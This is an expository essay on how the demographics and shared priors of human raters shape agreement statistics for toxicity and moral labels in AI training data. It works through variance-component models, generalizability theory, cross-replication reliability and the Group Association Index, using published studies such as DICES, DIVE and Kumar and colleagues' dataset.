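Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each rated five chatbot replies to prompts about gender, such as one asking why women are so annoying. The replies came from a model without safety filtering, which the researchers sometimes told to answer as a believer in patriarchy or as an empathetic person.

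Men rated the replies 18% less toxic and 21% less biased than women did. These percentages appear to be differences in the odds of a higher rating, not in the ratings themselves. Conservatives rated the replies 27% higher for emotional awareness than liberals did, and Black raters rated them 44% higher than white raters did. Neither politics nor race had a significant effect on toxicity ratings. A developer who collected only toxicity ratings could wrongly conclude that liberals and conservatives judge these replies the same way.

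Women found more harm than men in Ali and colleagues' study, in DIVE and in *PluriHarms*, but gender made almost no difference to toxicity ratings in Kumar and colleagues' study. Subject matter is a likely reason for the gap between women and men, at least in Ali and colleagues' study, where every prompt concerned gender.

Ali and colleagues adjusted for country, but they report effects only for gender, age, politics and ethnicity in their main results. A difference between the countries would be hard to interpret anyway, because German participants read machine translations. The terms "liberal" and "conservative" may also mean different things in the two countries.

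*Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (2025) also tested for an effect of location. It reports a strong general preference for replies that a developer had made safer, and no significant effect of location, language or experience. Yet participants with a South Asian first language were an estimated 50% less likely than native English speakers to prefer the safer reply. With only 57 participants, the study is poor evidence that background doesn't matter.

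### What happens when a model learns from one group

Ali and colleagues then trained language models on the ratings of different groups. Models trained on women's toxicity ratings produced slightly less toxic text than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings of emotional awareness scored slightly higher for that quality than those trained on conservatives'. The effects were fairly consistent across seven models. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the outputs for both qualities, and its scores matched human experts' judgments 85% of the time.

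The researchers also compared ways of handling disagreement. Training on every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 on their scale, compared with 0.158 for training on majority votes and 0.039 for training only on replies on which all raters agreed. Discarding informative disagreements may explain some of that last gap, but some must come from having less data, because raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the replies.

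## How shared priors raise agreement, and by how much

Most of the group differences described so far are modest, and people within a group differ a good deal. A norm that a whole rater pool shares can still raise agreement among the raters without making their labels more accurate. A simple statistical model shows how this happens and how large the effect would be for a norm of a given strength.

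### Three parts of a rating

Suppose that churchgoers and secular people score jokes for offensiveness. The model divides each score into three parts:

rating = intended value of the joke + the group's reaction to that joke + noise

In this example, the intended value is the joke's offensiveness, in whatever sense the dataset maker has chosen. The group's reaction is how far churchgoers as a group rate this particular joke above or below that value. This is a group-by-item effect, so it can vary from joke to joke, and churchgoers might rate a joke about a priest above the intended value and a joke about atheists below it. Noise is everything else, including slips, moods and the rater's personal quirks.

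Each part varies from joke to joke, and its variance measures how much. Let T be the variance of the intended value, G the variance of the group's reaction and E the variance of the noise. In this model, the three parts are independent, so a single rating has a variance of T + G + E. One group's reactions are also independent of another's. The example below uses invented values of 0.4 for T, 0.2 for G and 0.4 for E, which add up to 1.

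The correlation between two raters is the variance they share divided by the total. Two churchgoers share the intended value (T) and their group's reactions (G), so their correlation is (T + G) ÷ (T + G + E), or 0.60. A churchgoer and a secular rater share only the intended value, so their correlation is T ÷ (T + G + E), or 0.40. An analyst with ratings only from churchgoers would take the whole 0.60 as reliable signal, although a third of it comes from the churchgoers' shared prior.

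In a mixed pool, two raters drawn at random sometimes belong to the same group and sometimes don't. The chance that they do is the sum of the squared group shares. For two equal groups, it is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. The average correlation between two raters is therefore:

single-rater reliability = (T + G × sum of squared shares) ÷ (T + G + E)

Reliability comes to 0.60 for one group, 0.50 for two equal groups and 0.45 for four. A pool of eight secular raters and two churchgoers has a sum of squared shares of 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, which gives a reliability of 0.54. Dropping the two churchgoers for disagreeing with the majority would raise it to 0.60.

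### Averaging ten raters

Dataset makers usually combine several ratings. The reliability of an average is its correlation with the average of another set of raters recruited in the same way. For n raters with a single-rater reliability of r, the standard formula is:

reliability of the average = n × r ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With ten churchgoers, this is 6 ÷ 6.4, or 0.94. A dataset maker would be delighted with that figure.

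Agreement among raters is separate from how well their average tracks the intended value. Averaging the ratings of ten churchgoers divides the variance of the noise by ten but leaves T and G unchanged, so the average has a variance of 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.04 = 0.64. The intended value accounts for only 0.4 of this, so its correlation with the average is the square root of 0.4 ÷ 0.64, or 0.79. The table gives the same calculations for mixed pools, where the ten raters for each joke are drawn at random.

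| Pool | Reliability of one rater | Reliability of the average of ten | Correlation of that average with the intended value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Two equal groups | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Four equal groups | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

As the pool becomes more mixed, reliability falls but the labels improve, so a dataset maker who picked the most reliable of these pools would get the worst labels.

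Hiring more churchgoers would not solve the problem. The variance of their average is T + G + E ÷ n, and only the last term shrinks as n grows. With 100 churchgoers, reliability is 0.99, but the correlation with the intended value is only 0.81 and can never exceed 0.82, the square root of 0.4 ÷ 0.6. Four raters drawn at random from the four-group pool reach a correlation of 0.83, which is higher than any number of churchgoers could reach.

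*From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) includes a similar limit in a model of people who estimate how others see a text. Averaging their estimates can't remove all of the error, and the paper calls the part that remains an "irreducible correlation floor". People tend to assume that others like them think as they do, which raises the floor in this model.

### What the model assumes

In the model, the intended value is what all the groups have in common. This is an assumption about the label's purpose, and a dataset maker could reasonably want something else. If the label is meant to record what churchgoers find offensive, their shared reactions are part of the target, and the average rating from ten churchgoers has a correlation of 0.97 with that target. If the label is meant to record the average view of a population that is half churchgoing and half secular, the correlation is 0.88 for ten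 churchgoers and 0.95 for ten raters from a balanced pool.

Diversifying a pool exposes only the priors on which the new raters differ from the old ones, so a prior that every group shares would go undetected. Suppose a quarter of T is really a prejudice that all four groups hold against some outsider. The four-group pool's correlation with the intended value would be 0.77 instead of 0.89, but every reliability in the table would stay the same.

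The groups' reactions may not be independent either. Baptists and Methodists probably react to many jokes in similar ways, so adding Methodists to a pool of Baptists would help less than the formula implies. Other groups may react in opposite ways. If churchgoers and secular people had exactly opposite reactions, ratings from one member of each group would correlate at only (T − G) ÷ (T + G + E), or 0.20. A balanced pool would then have low reliability, but its labels would be good because the opposite reactions would cancel out in the average.

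A group-by-item effect doesn't have to come from moral norms either. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) divides the variation in human labels into the difficulty of the items, the general tendencies of the raters and the fit between particular raters and particular items. It cautions that a large rater-item effect doesn't prove that there are several valid answers, because some raters could be specialists and others novices. The South African raters who may have missed the reference in the joke about Harlem are a possible example.

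### Generalizability theory

Exam boards face a similar problem with markers, and researchers who study tests handle it with generalizability theory, a method of dividing the variation in scores among its sources. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) applies it to the scores that two people and seven AI raters gave to essays by 30 students. The students are the "object of measurement", meaning the scores are supposed to tell them apart. The writing tasks and the raters are "facets", conditions that could have been different. The analysis estimates how much of the variance comes from students, tasks, raters and each combination of these. A "decision study" then uses these estimates to predict how dependable the scores would be with more tasks or more raters.

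For moral labels, the items are the object of measurement, and raters and their groups are facets. T is the variance of the items and G is the interaction between items and groups. E combines the interaction between items and individual raters with plain inconsistency, which researchers can separate only if raters judge some items twice. If the groups contribute equal numbers of raters, the dependability of the average is:

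generalizability coefficient = T ÷ (T + G ÷ number of groups + E ÷ number of raters)

For ten churchgoers this is 0.4 ÷ 0.64, or 0.63, although their reliability was 0.94. The reliability measures how well another ten churchgoers would reproduce the scores, while the 0.63 measures how well the scores carry over to raters from any group. The analyst could not calculate the 0.63 from the churchgoers' ratings alone, because those ratings show only that T + G is 0.6. They would look the same if T were 0.6 and G were zero.

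*Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) applies the theory to a subjective task with no moral content, in which three people rated emojis that language models had chosen for sentences. Differences in how high the raters scored overall accounted for 29.1% of the variance that the analysis divided up. Raters' different reactions to particular sentences accounted for another 22.9%, and the sentences themselves for only 7.3%. Differences between the language models, which the ratings were meant to measure, made up 0.7% of the total variation. Removing any one of the three raters could change which model came first.

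Its formula accounts for raters favouring different models with a term like G. The error from this term shrinks only with more raters, not with more sentences per rater. Likewise, the error from G shrinks only with more groups, not with more raters per group.

### Severity differences

The model has so far treated everyone as equally strict. In the table below, four comments receive scores from three imaginary raters.

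| Comment | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| **Correlation with A** | | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| **Alpha with A** | | 0.71 | 0.65 |

B is one point stricter than A on all four comments, while C is one point stricter on two and one point more lenient on the other two. The correlation with A is clearly different for B and C because a constant difference between raters doesn't affect it. Krippendorff's alpha is nearly the same for both because it counts any difference between two scores as disagreement.

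Low alpha between two groups can therefore mean that they differ in strictness, that they object to different things, or both. Suppose that churchgoers also score every joke half a standard deviation higher than secular raters. The correlation between a churchgoer's scores and a secular rater's would still be 0.40, but their alpha would be 0.32. Among churchgoers alone, alpha would stay at 0.60 because they are all equally strict. Neither measure can therefore detect that a whole pool is too strict or too lenient by the same amount.

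*Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) sets out two coefficients from generalizability theory, one using relative error and the other absolute error. Relative error includes only differences in how raters order people, while absolute error also includes differences in the overall level of their scores. Relative error is enough if a researcher wants to know which of two comments is more offensive. But moral labels usually depend on a cut-off, such as a score of 2 or above, so absolute error matters because a stricter pool will put more comments at or above the cut-off.

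### Evidence that group membership explains little

This matters in practice only if G is reasonably large, and several studies suggest that it isn't. They draw on an old warning about the "ecological fallacy", which is inferring how individuals behave from their group's average.

*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct test. It used 111,780 ratings by 5,002 people from Kumar and colleagues' dataset to train a model to predict each person's ratings. The model had a shared component that processed the comments and a separate layer for each rater. A second version added layers for demographic groups, so that all women, for instance, shared one. A third version assigned the raters to random groups of the same sizes instead.

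The demographic layers made no significant difference. For women's ratings, the average F1 score was 62.2 without group layers, 62.3 with layers for gender and 62.4 with random groups. For men's ratings, the scores were 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6 respectively. Layers for age, education and sexual orientation did no better. Because a group layer can raise the prediction for one comment and lower it for another, this test could have detected a group-by-item effect. The result is good evidence against a large G for these four traits, at least among Americans rating general toxicity.

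This result is weaker evidence about whether groups differ at all. The model had already learned from each person's other ratings, about 22 per person before the researchers set some aside for testing. If a woman's own ratings already show how she reacts to sexist comments, adding her gender would improve the predictions little, even if women do react differently from men. Orlikowski and colleagues make this point, and note that Gordon and colleagues did find a benefit from group information in the same dataset, though their baseline was a model that predicted only the combined label.

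Orlikowski and colleagues also left out politics and religion, although the dataset records both, and religion had the largest effect in Kumar and colleagues' analysis. They expected group layers to help more in datasets where the comments are about the groups themselves.

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You Are What You Annotate*, also found that differences between individual raters matter. They gave each rater a numerical profile, learned from that person's labels, and tested whether it improved predictions in eight datasets. On a sentiment dataset with 1,481 raters, the profiles raised one model's accuracy from 47% to 65%. The profiles did not help with new raters, whose labels the model had never seen, and on the sentiment data they reduced accuracy for these raters from 44% to 38%.

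In one of the eight datasets, three Muslim immigrants to Britain and three other people labelled tweets about Brexit for hate speech. One tweet claimed that Islam has no place in Europe. Two of the three non-Muslims called it hateful, but only one of the three Muslims did. Six people are too few to establish a general pattern, but the example shows that people who share a religion can disagree about whether a tweet against it is hateful.

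Deng and colleagues had detailed demographics for only one of their eight datasets, the sentiment dataset, and list their limited study of demographic effects as a weakness. In that dataset, raters who labelled in similar ways fell into clusters with different typical demographics, which if anything suggests that background played some part. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues, 2025) therefore overstates these findings when it cites them as showing, across eight datasets, that traits such as age, income and politics explain only a limited part of the variation between raters.

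Henderson and colleagues' own experiment used 212,000 moral judgments from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Their model predicted a commenter's verdict with 71.4% accuracy from five of that person's comments on similar situations, and with 67.1% from five random comments, so comments on similar cases seem informative. But about 70% of verdicts cleared the person who asked, so always guessing "not in the wrong" would have done nearly as well as the better method. An individual's moral judgments are hard to predict even with personal information, so demographics aren't very unusual in improving predictions only slightly.

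### Tuning by group and agreement within a group

Another common argument against group effects is that Kumar and colleagues found only small gains from adjusting the classifier Perspective to demographic groups. They looked for the cut-off on Perspective's scores that best matched which comments people did not want to see. Compared with a single cut-off for everyone, a separate one for each group changed accuracy by between −2.7% (race) and 20.6% (age), with a gain of 10.8% for religion and none for politics. A personal cut-off for each rater raised accuracy from 0.37 to 0.68, which they report as an 86% gain.

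But a cut-off can correct only for strictness. If conservatives and liberals are equally strict but object to different comments, the best cut-off for both may be the same, so the zero for politics is not evidence that G is zero. Davani and colleagues' shares of the variation for individuals (39.5%), countries (2.9%) and regions (0.7%) have the same limit.

Individuals surely differ more than groups do, but the comparison with individuals probably exaggerates the contrast too. Each person rated only 20 comments, and Kumar and colleagues appear to have chosen the personal cut-off and measured its accuracy on the same 20. They set the cut-off at the maximum for people who did not want to remove any comments, which makes the classifier almost automatically right for those people. The 86% figure would be lower on new comments.

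A better check for a group-by-item effect is whether people agree more with members of their own group. Biester, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender Across NLP Tasks*, tested whether raters agreed more with the combined ratings of others of their own gender than with those of the other gender. Their four datasets covered emotions in headlines, similarity between words, sentiment, and whether a writer was committed to a claim. None of the differences was significant. Most raters agreed more with the combined answer of all raters than with that of their own gender, which suggests that the number of ratings mattered more than the raters' gender.

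Biester and colleagues' only significant result was that men used the "somewhat positive" and "somewhat negative" options more in the sentiment data (p = 0.02), perhaps because men use the scale differently. But none of the four tasks involved a moral judgment, and one had only three raters of each gender. They warn against extending the result to hate speech, where a comment may attack the rater's own group. Xu and Jurgens also conclude that the effect of identity depends on the task. The study gives reason to doubt that gender affects every kind of label, but it can't show how large G is for offensiveness.

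### Which raters react to which comments

In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) analysed four datasets, including those of Kumar, Davani, and Pei and Jurgens. For each, they estimated together the effects of raters' traits, of text features such as the number of slurs, and of combinations of the two. The effect of a trait by itself is a severity difference, meaning that one group rates more strictly overall. The effect of a trait combined with a text feature is a group-by-item effect, meaning that the difference between groups depends on the comment.

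There were up to 5,264 possible effects, and many would look important by chance. Maurer and colleagues therefore used a method that pulls small or uncertain estimates towards zero, and they kept only effects whose 90% interval excluded zero. Unlike most earlier analyses, their models also allowed for differences in strictness between raters.

In Pei and Jurgens' data on offensiveness, no trait had a clear effect by itself. The differences by race and age that they had reported disappeared, probably because the new model accounted for each rater's strictness. But two combinations of trait and text still had clear effects. Hateful words raised older raters' scores more than younger raters', and men and women responded differently to comments that named individuals. In a separate hate speech dataset, no single trait had a clear effect either, but three combinations of trait and text did.

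Maurer and colleagues then split Davani and colleagues' raters into two random halves and analysed each. Around 40% of the surviving effects combined a rater's trait with a feature of the text. For example, women may give higher ratings to comments containing slurs about prostitution. Roughly half of all the surviving effects appeared in both halves. Concern for care was the only rater trait with a clear effect by itself in both halves.

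These results suggest that studies of average strictness have measured the wrong thing. But Maurer and colleagues count the effects without reporting how much of the variance the combinations explain. Several of the effects may also be false. In the hate speech data, Hindu raters appeared more lenient about comments with unusual spelling and slang, but the researchers traced this to an accident in who had rated which comments. Their models also did not allow individuals to differ in how strongly they react to a feature such as slurs, because that would have taken too much computation. Leaving this out tends to make group reactions look more certain than they are.

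In Kumar and colleagues' data, the clearest predictors of toxicity ratings were whether raters were fine with seeing a comment and whether they thought it should be removed. These answers predicted the ratings better than any demographic trait, as one would expect, but they are so close to being the same judgment as the rating that they can't explain why people disagree.

### A small average effect

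A narrow pool does much less harm if G is much smaller than in the worked example. The next table compares a single group with four equal groups for different values of G, with T fixed at 0.4 and the total variance at 1.

| G | Reliability of one rater, one group | Reliability of one rater, four groups | Ten raters and the intended value, one group | Ten raters and the intended value, four groups |
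|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.420 | 0.405 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| 0.05 | 0.450 | 0.413 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| 0.10 | 0.500 | 0.425 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| 0.20 | 0.600 | 0.450 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

When G is 0.02, mixing the pool lowers reliability by less than 0.02 and hardly improves the labels. Few studies could detect the change, and a dataset maker with a limited budget might reasonably hire more raters from the same pool instead.

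G is an average over all the items, so it can be small even when groups differ sharply on a few of them. Two groups might agree on 950 of 1,000 comments and disagree on the other 50. The first group rates 25 of these 0.6 standard deviations above the intended value and the other 25 the same distance below it, and the second group does the reverse. G is then 0.05 × 0.6², or 0.018. The two groups are equally strict overall, and a survey of all 1,000 comments would find that the group effect explained less than 2% of the variance.

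Suppose also that the intended values of the 50 comments lie right at the cut-off for "offensive". If the noise follows a bell curve, a rater from the group that objects to a comment would call it offensive about 78% of the time, and a rater from the other group about 22% of the time. For a majority of five raters, the figures would be about 93% and 7%. The labels of nearly all 50 comments, or about 5% of the dataset, would therefore depend on which group the raters came from. Rastogi and colleagues' simulated panels gave a similar figure: changing the group reversed the verdict on about 6% of images in the "bias" category.

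The example places every disputed comment at the cut-off, which makes reversals as likely as possible. The same difference between the groups would rarely change the majority on a plainly offensive comment. But dataset makers often seek out borderline comments, and disputes about moderation tend to be about them.

The objection that demographics explain little is therefore right about the average comment. For gender, age and education, taken singly, most of the agreement in a narrow pool probably comes from the comments themselves, and a dataset maker has no reason to distrust a high alpha just because the raters are all young or all women. The evidence is much thinner for religion and politics, which the best test left out, and for comments about the raters' own groups. Raters in real pools are also alike in several ways at once. A team of liberal, secular graduates may share more reactions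 than people who share only their age, and none of these studies estimates G for such a group.

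## How reliability statistics change when the pool is diversified

An analyst can't measure a pool's shared priors from that pool's ratings alone, but if a second pool labels the same items, the analyst can compare agreement within each pool with agreement between them. Researchers have done this for facial expressions, chatbot conversations, offensive comments and generated images. Their results roughly show how much a narrow pool inflates agreement and how alpha changes when a dataset maker broadens the pool.

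### Agreement between two pools

Cross-replication reliability, or xRR, is the chance-corrected agreement between raters from two different pools. Wong and colleagues calculate it much as they would calculate kappa, except that every pair of ratings contains one from each pool:

xRR = 1 − (disagreement between the pools on the same item ÷ disagreement between the pools on items paired at random)

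A low xRR can mean that the pools judge the items differently, or only that raters in both pools are inconsistent. Wong and colleagues therefore also compare it with the inter-rater reliability (IRR) inside each pool:

normalised xRR = xRR ÷ √(IRR of one pool × IRR of the other)

A normalised xRR of 1 means that raters agree as well across the pools as within them. In the earlier example of churchgoers and secular raters, reliability was 0.60 within each group and 0.40 between them, so normalised xRR is 0.67. The formula adapts a correction that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904. Normalised xRR approximates the correlation that the two pools' average scores would have if neither contained noise.

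Wong and colleagues had raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur make four million judgments of facial expressions in videos. The videos, platform and rating form were the same in all three cities. The table gives results for four of the labels, with normalised xRR in brackets.

| | Love | Contentment | Contemplation | Awe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **IRR within a city** | | | | |
| Mexico City | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
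| Budapest | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Kuala Lumpur | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.34 |
| **xRR between cities** | | | | |
| Mexico City and Budapest | 0.52 (0.91) | 0.27 (0.85) | 0.07 (0.90) | 0.08 (0.69) |
| Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur | 0.60 (0.96) | −0.03 (−0.06) | 0.04 (0.19) | 0.04 (0.21) |
| Budapest and Kuala Lumpur | 0.48 (0.80) | −0.01 (−0.03) | 0.04 (0.14) | 0.06 (0.28) |

Raters in all three cities largely agreed about love. For contentment, the normalised xRR between Mexico City and Budapest is a respectable 0.85. The raw xRR is only 0.27, but raters in Budapest reached only 0.23 among themselves. Raters in Kuala Lumpur agreed with one another about contentment more than raters in either of the other cities did, but they agreed with raters in those cities no more than chance. They seem to have shared an idea of what a contented face looks like that raters elsewhere did not.

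Kuala Lumpur's raters had the highest internal agreement for all four labels. A dataset maker who chose a pool by its IRR would have picked them each time, but their judgments of contentment and contemplation bear little relation to those from the other cities. Wong and colleagues do not establish why the judgments differ. Kuala Lumpur's raters may have read faces differently, understood the words differently, or picked up a local convention for the task.

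For awe, agreement between Mexico City and Budapest is low mostly because agreement within each city is low. This doesn't explain Kuala Lumpur's low agreement with the other cities. Its raters reached 0.34 among themselves, but normalised xRR with the other cities was only 0.21 and 0.28.

Normalised xRR is unstable when the IRRs are tiny. For contemplation in Mexico City and Budapest, the divisor is 0.08. If the xRR were 0.05 instead of 0.07, the normalised figure would be 0.64 instead of 0.90. Wong and colleagues give no confidence intervals for either measure, though they suggest estimating them by resampling the data.

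### One group against everyone else

In a mixed pool, an analyst can treat each demographic group as a pool of its own. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, proposed the Group Association Index (GAI) for this purpose:

GAI = agreement within the group ÷ agreement between the group and everyone else

The GAI is a group's internal agreement, measured by alpha, divided by its agreement with everyone else, measured by xRR. A GAI of 1 means that members agree with one another no more than they do with outsiders. For the churchgoers, alpha is 0.60 and xRR is 0.40, so the GAI is 1.5.

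Prabhakaran and colleagues use a permutation test to check whether a GAI could be due to chance. They keep every rater's answers but shuffle the demographic profiles among the raters, so that "white men" becomes a random group with the same number of people, and then recalculate the GAI. After many shuffles, they count how often a random group scores at least as high as the real one. An ordinary significance test would wrongly treat the ratings as independent, even though each person rated many items.

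They applied the index to the 350 chatbot conversations in DICES and to Davani and colleagues' offensiveness ratings from 21 countries. The last column of the table adds a rough estimate of normalised xRR. The estimate assumes that agreement among everyone else was about 0.17 for the chatbot conversations and 0.11 for the comments, close to the figures for broad groups such as men and women.

| Group | Within | With everyone else | GAI | Normalised xRR (rough) |
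|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chatbot safety** | | | | |
| White men | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 | 0.9 |
| Latino women | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 | 1.0 |
| Black women | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 | 1.0 |
| White women | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 | 1.1 |
| Asian women | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 | 1.2 |
| **Offensive comments** | | | | |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.142 | 0.104 | 1.36 | 0.8 |
| North America | 0.143 | 0.110 | 1.31 | 0.9 |
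| Western Europe | 0.135 | 0.111 | 1.22 | 0.9 |
| Sinosphere | 0.087 | 0.087 | 1.00 | 0.9 |

People from the same region usually agreed more with one another than with outsiders, and six of the eight regions had a GAI significantly above 1. But a GAI of 1.31 reflected only a small absolute increase in agreement, from 0.110 to 0.143. If a pool of North Americans has an alpha of 0.7 for offensiveness, shared nationality is unlikely to be the main reason. Clearer items, stricter instructions or a narrower pool are more likely explanations.

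A demographic group can also agree less than a random set of raters. The nine Asian women in DICES agreed with one another about half as well as they agreed with everyone else. This may be partly because South Asian and East Asian women leaned in opposite directions on chatbot safety, as Homan and colleagues found. One erratic rater could also lower the figure considerably, since each rater belongs to eight of the 36 pairs. A single rater could likewise have a large effect on the figure for the nine white men.

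Agreement also differed between age groups within a region. Among Sinosphere raters aged 30 to 50, agreement was only 0.033 within the group and 0.082 with everyone else, while for those over 50 it was 0.137 and 0.061. The region's overall GAI of 1.00 does not show these differences.

GAI has a weakness that normalised xRR avoids. If members of a group are more careful than other raters, each pair within the group contains two careful people and each pair with an outsider contains only one, so the GAI will exceed 1 even if the group judges the items as everyone else does. This probably happened with the Latino women, who had the highest agreement with outsiders as well as with one another, and whose normalised xRR is about 1. The raters from the Sinosphere may be the reverse case, with a somewhat distinct view and less consistent ratings cancelling out to give a GAI of 1.00. My estimates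 are too rough to settle any single case, but published GAIs should come with the figures for agreement within the group and with outsiders.

Rastogi and colleagues calculated GAIs for the generated images in DIVE. Most values for broad groups were close to 1: 1.12 for Black raters, 1.06 for white raters, 1.04 for women and 0.98 for men. Combinations of age and ethnicity varied more. The GAI was 1.39 for Black raters aged 18 to 27 and 1.30 for those aged 28 to 43, but 1.06 for those aged 44 or over. Latino and East Asian raters aged 44 or over each had a GAI of 0.83. A pool of young Black raters would probably produce a noticeably higher alpha than a mixed pool, but a pool of older Latino raters would not.

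### When alpha falls, stays or rises

We can use these figures to predict roughly what happens when a dataset maker brings in new people. If a large pool is split evenly between two groups, about a quarter of rater pairs come from the first group, a quarter come from the second, and half are mixed. Alpha for the whole pool is therefore roughly a quarter of each group's own agreement plus half of the agreement between them.

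| Original pool | New half of the pool | Alpha before | Alpha after (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico City, contentment | Kuala Lumpur | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Mexico City, love | Kuala Lumpur | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| White men, chatbot safety | Everyone else | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Sinosphere, offensiveness | Everyone else | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Asian women, chatbot safety | Everyone else | 0.07 | 0.13 |

Alpha falls when the original raters share something that the new ones don't, and rises when the new raters are more consistent than the old. It can also stay the same, either because the raters' backgrounds make no difference or because these two effects cancel out.

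Raters within each city answered fairly consistently on contentment, but the two cities' answers were unrelated. A dataset maker who saw only the 0.25 would probably blame an ambiguous task. Clearer guidelines might bring the cities into agreement, but they might equally impose one city's reading on the other. The maker needs each city's agreement figures to know that this choice exists.

A few more raters per item can make up for a modest fall in alpha. If single-rater reliability is 0.22, the average of ten raters has a reliability of 0.74. At 0.18, it takes 13 raters to match that. Pei and Jurgens reported an alpha of only 0.29, but with nearly nine ratings per comment, the average has a reliability of about 0.78. Their averages also correlated at 0.67 with the comments' original scores.

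### Five raters in different teams

Replacing one rater can change alpha more than these demographic differences do. For *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, Pastor and Oostdijk (2026) asked five trained raters whether tweets about Covid-19 or immigration left part of an argument unstated and, if so, whether the missing part was a premise or the conclusion. Three raters labelled each batch of about 185 tweets, all following the same guidelines.

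| Raters | Alpha for each batch |
|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.75, 0.69 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 0.54, 0.38, 0.32 |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 0.28, 0.22 |

Pastor and Oostdijk attribute the range mainly to who was on the team. Their best evidence is a separate set of 186 tweets that all five raters labelled, so differences between tweets can't explain why some pairs agreed more than others. Pairs among raters 1, 2 and 3 reached kappas of up to 0.80, while raters 4 and 5 agreed less with the rest. Alpha for all five was 0.37.

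But team membership can't be the whole explanation, since raters 2, 3 and 4 ranged from 0.32 to 0.54 with no change of personnel. Some batches may have been harder. Tiredness may have mattered too, because the raters reported that their work got noticeably worse after about two hours in a day.

The label concerns the structure of an argument, not its morality, and five raters can't represent social groups. Nobody knows whether raters 1, 2 and 3 shared a political outlook or just read the guidelines the same way. But if the project had hired only those three, it could have reported an alpha of about 0.7 and had no sign that two other trained raters read the tweets differently.

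### A different mix of labels

New raters can also change alpha by using the labels at different rates. Anna and Ben, the imaginary raters from the polite forum, agreed on 90% of comments but had a kappa of only 0.23. Suppose two stricter people, Cara and Dan, read the same 100 comments. They both object to 10, and each objects to 5 more that the other accepts. They also agree on 90% of comments, but their kappa is 0.61, more than double Anna and Ben's.

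In *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* (2026), two trained raters judged whether texts were relevant to various social groups. They agreed on about 90% of texts for both age and body weight, but kappa was 0.81 for age and 0.69 for weight. The paper attributes the lower kappa to a difference in how often the two raters said yes. That difference may explain which texts they disagreed on, but not why kappa was lower at nearly the same percent agreement. The published figures imply chance agreement of about 0.50 for age and 0.66 for weight, so one answer must have been much more common than the other for weight.

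The same thing happened in the political tweets. Raters 2, 3 and 4 agreed 75% of the time in one batch and 73% in another, but their alpha was lower in the first batch (0.32 against 0.38).

The choice of measure can change which group looks most united. Prabhakaran and colleagues also calculated the average share of each group that chose its most popular answer. White raters in DICES were the most united racial group by that measure, at 74%, but tied with Asian raters as the least united by alpha, at 0.145. White men in particular called conversations safe nearly three times as often as unsafe, which produces many matching answers, but alpha discounts most of those matches.

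Prabhakaran and colleagues also attribute white men's high alpha to this preference for "safe". That seems doubtful, because the correction for chance removes agreement that comes from a shared preference for one answer. On a rough calculation, the preference would lower white men's agreement with everyone else by perhaps 2 or 3%, but that agreement was about a fifth lower than their agreement with one another. White men must also have agreed with one another about which conversations were unsafe.

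### Stricter raters and new raters

A difference in strictness between groups lowers xRR, just as it lowers alpha. If the only difference between churchgoers and secular people were that churchgoers scored every joke half a standard deviation higher, the churchgoers' GAI would be about 1.13. Several of the significant GAIs in DICES and DIVE are no higher than that. Analysts should therefore compare the groups' average scores before concluding from a GAI that the groups object to different things.

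People who are new to a task are also often too strict. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication*, Baes, Kang and colleagues (2026) had academic psychologists judge whether news stories and Reddit posts expressed stigma. In the second round, three experienced raters reached an agreement of 0.62 on AC1, a chance-corrected statistic that is less sensitive than kappa to rare labels. In the third round, a doctoral student replaced one of the professors, and agreement fell to 0.22.

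The change in texts is unlikely to be the main cause of the lower agreement in the third round, even though the team had begun to pick harder cases. Agreement between the two people who stayed fell only from 0.52 to 0.49. The newcomer's agreement with them was 0.08 and 0.11.

The newcomer marked 67% of texts as stigmatising, and the other two marked 30% and 25%. With those rates, even if the newcomer had marked every text that the others marked, they would have disagreed with one colleague on at least 37% of texts and with the other on at least 42%. They actually disagreed on 45% and 46%. Most of the fall in agreement therefore came from a difference in strictness, and Baes and colleagues responded by sharpening their rules, especially for distinguishing texts that display stigma from those that only discuss it.

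When a dataset maker diversifies a pool, the new recruits often differ from the old raters in both background and experience. If alpha drops, the maker may wrongly attribute the drop to the recruits' background or to a lack of training. A fairer test would be to also recruit new people from the original group, train everyone the same way, and compare the two sets of newcomers.

### How many raters from each group

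Measuring agreement within a group requires at least two raters from that group to label the same item, and some diverse datasets don't meet this condition. *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (2023) recruited people from six groups defined by age and ethnicity, and collected one label per item from each group. This design allows comparisons between groups, but it can't show whether two people from the same group would have given the same answer.

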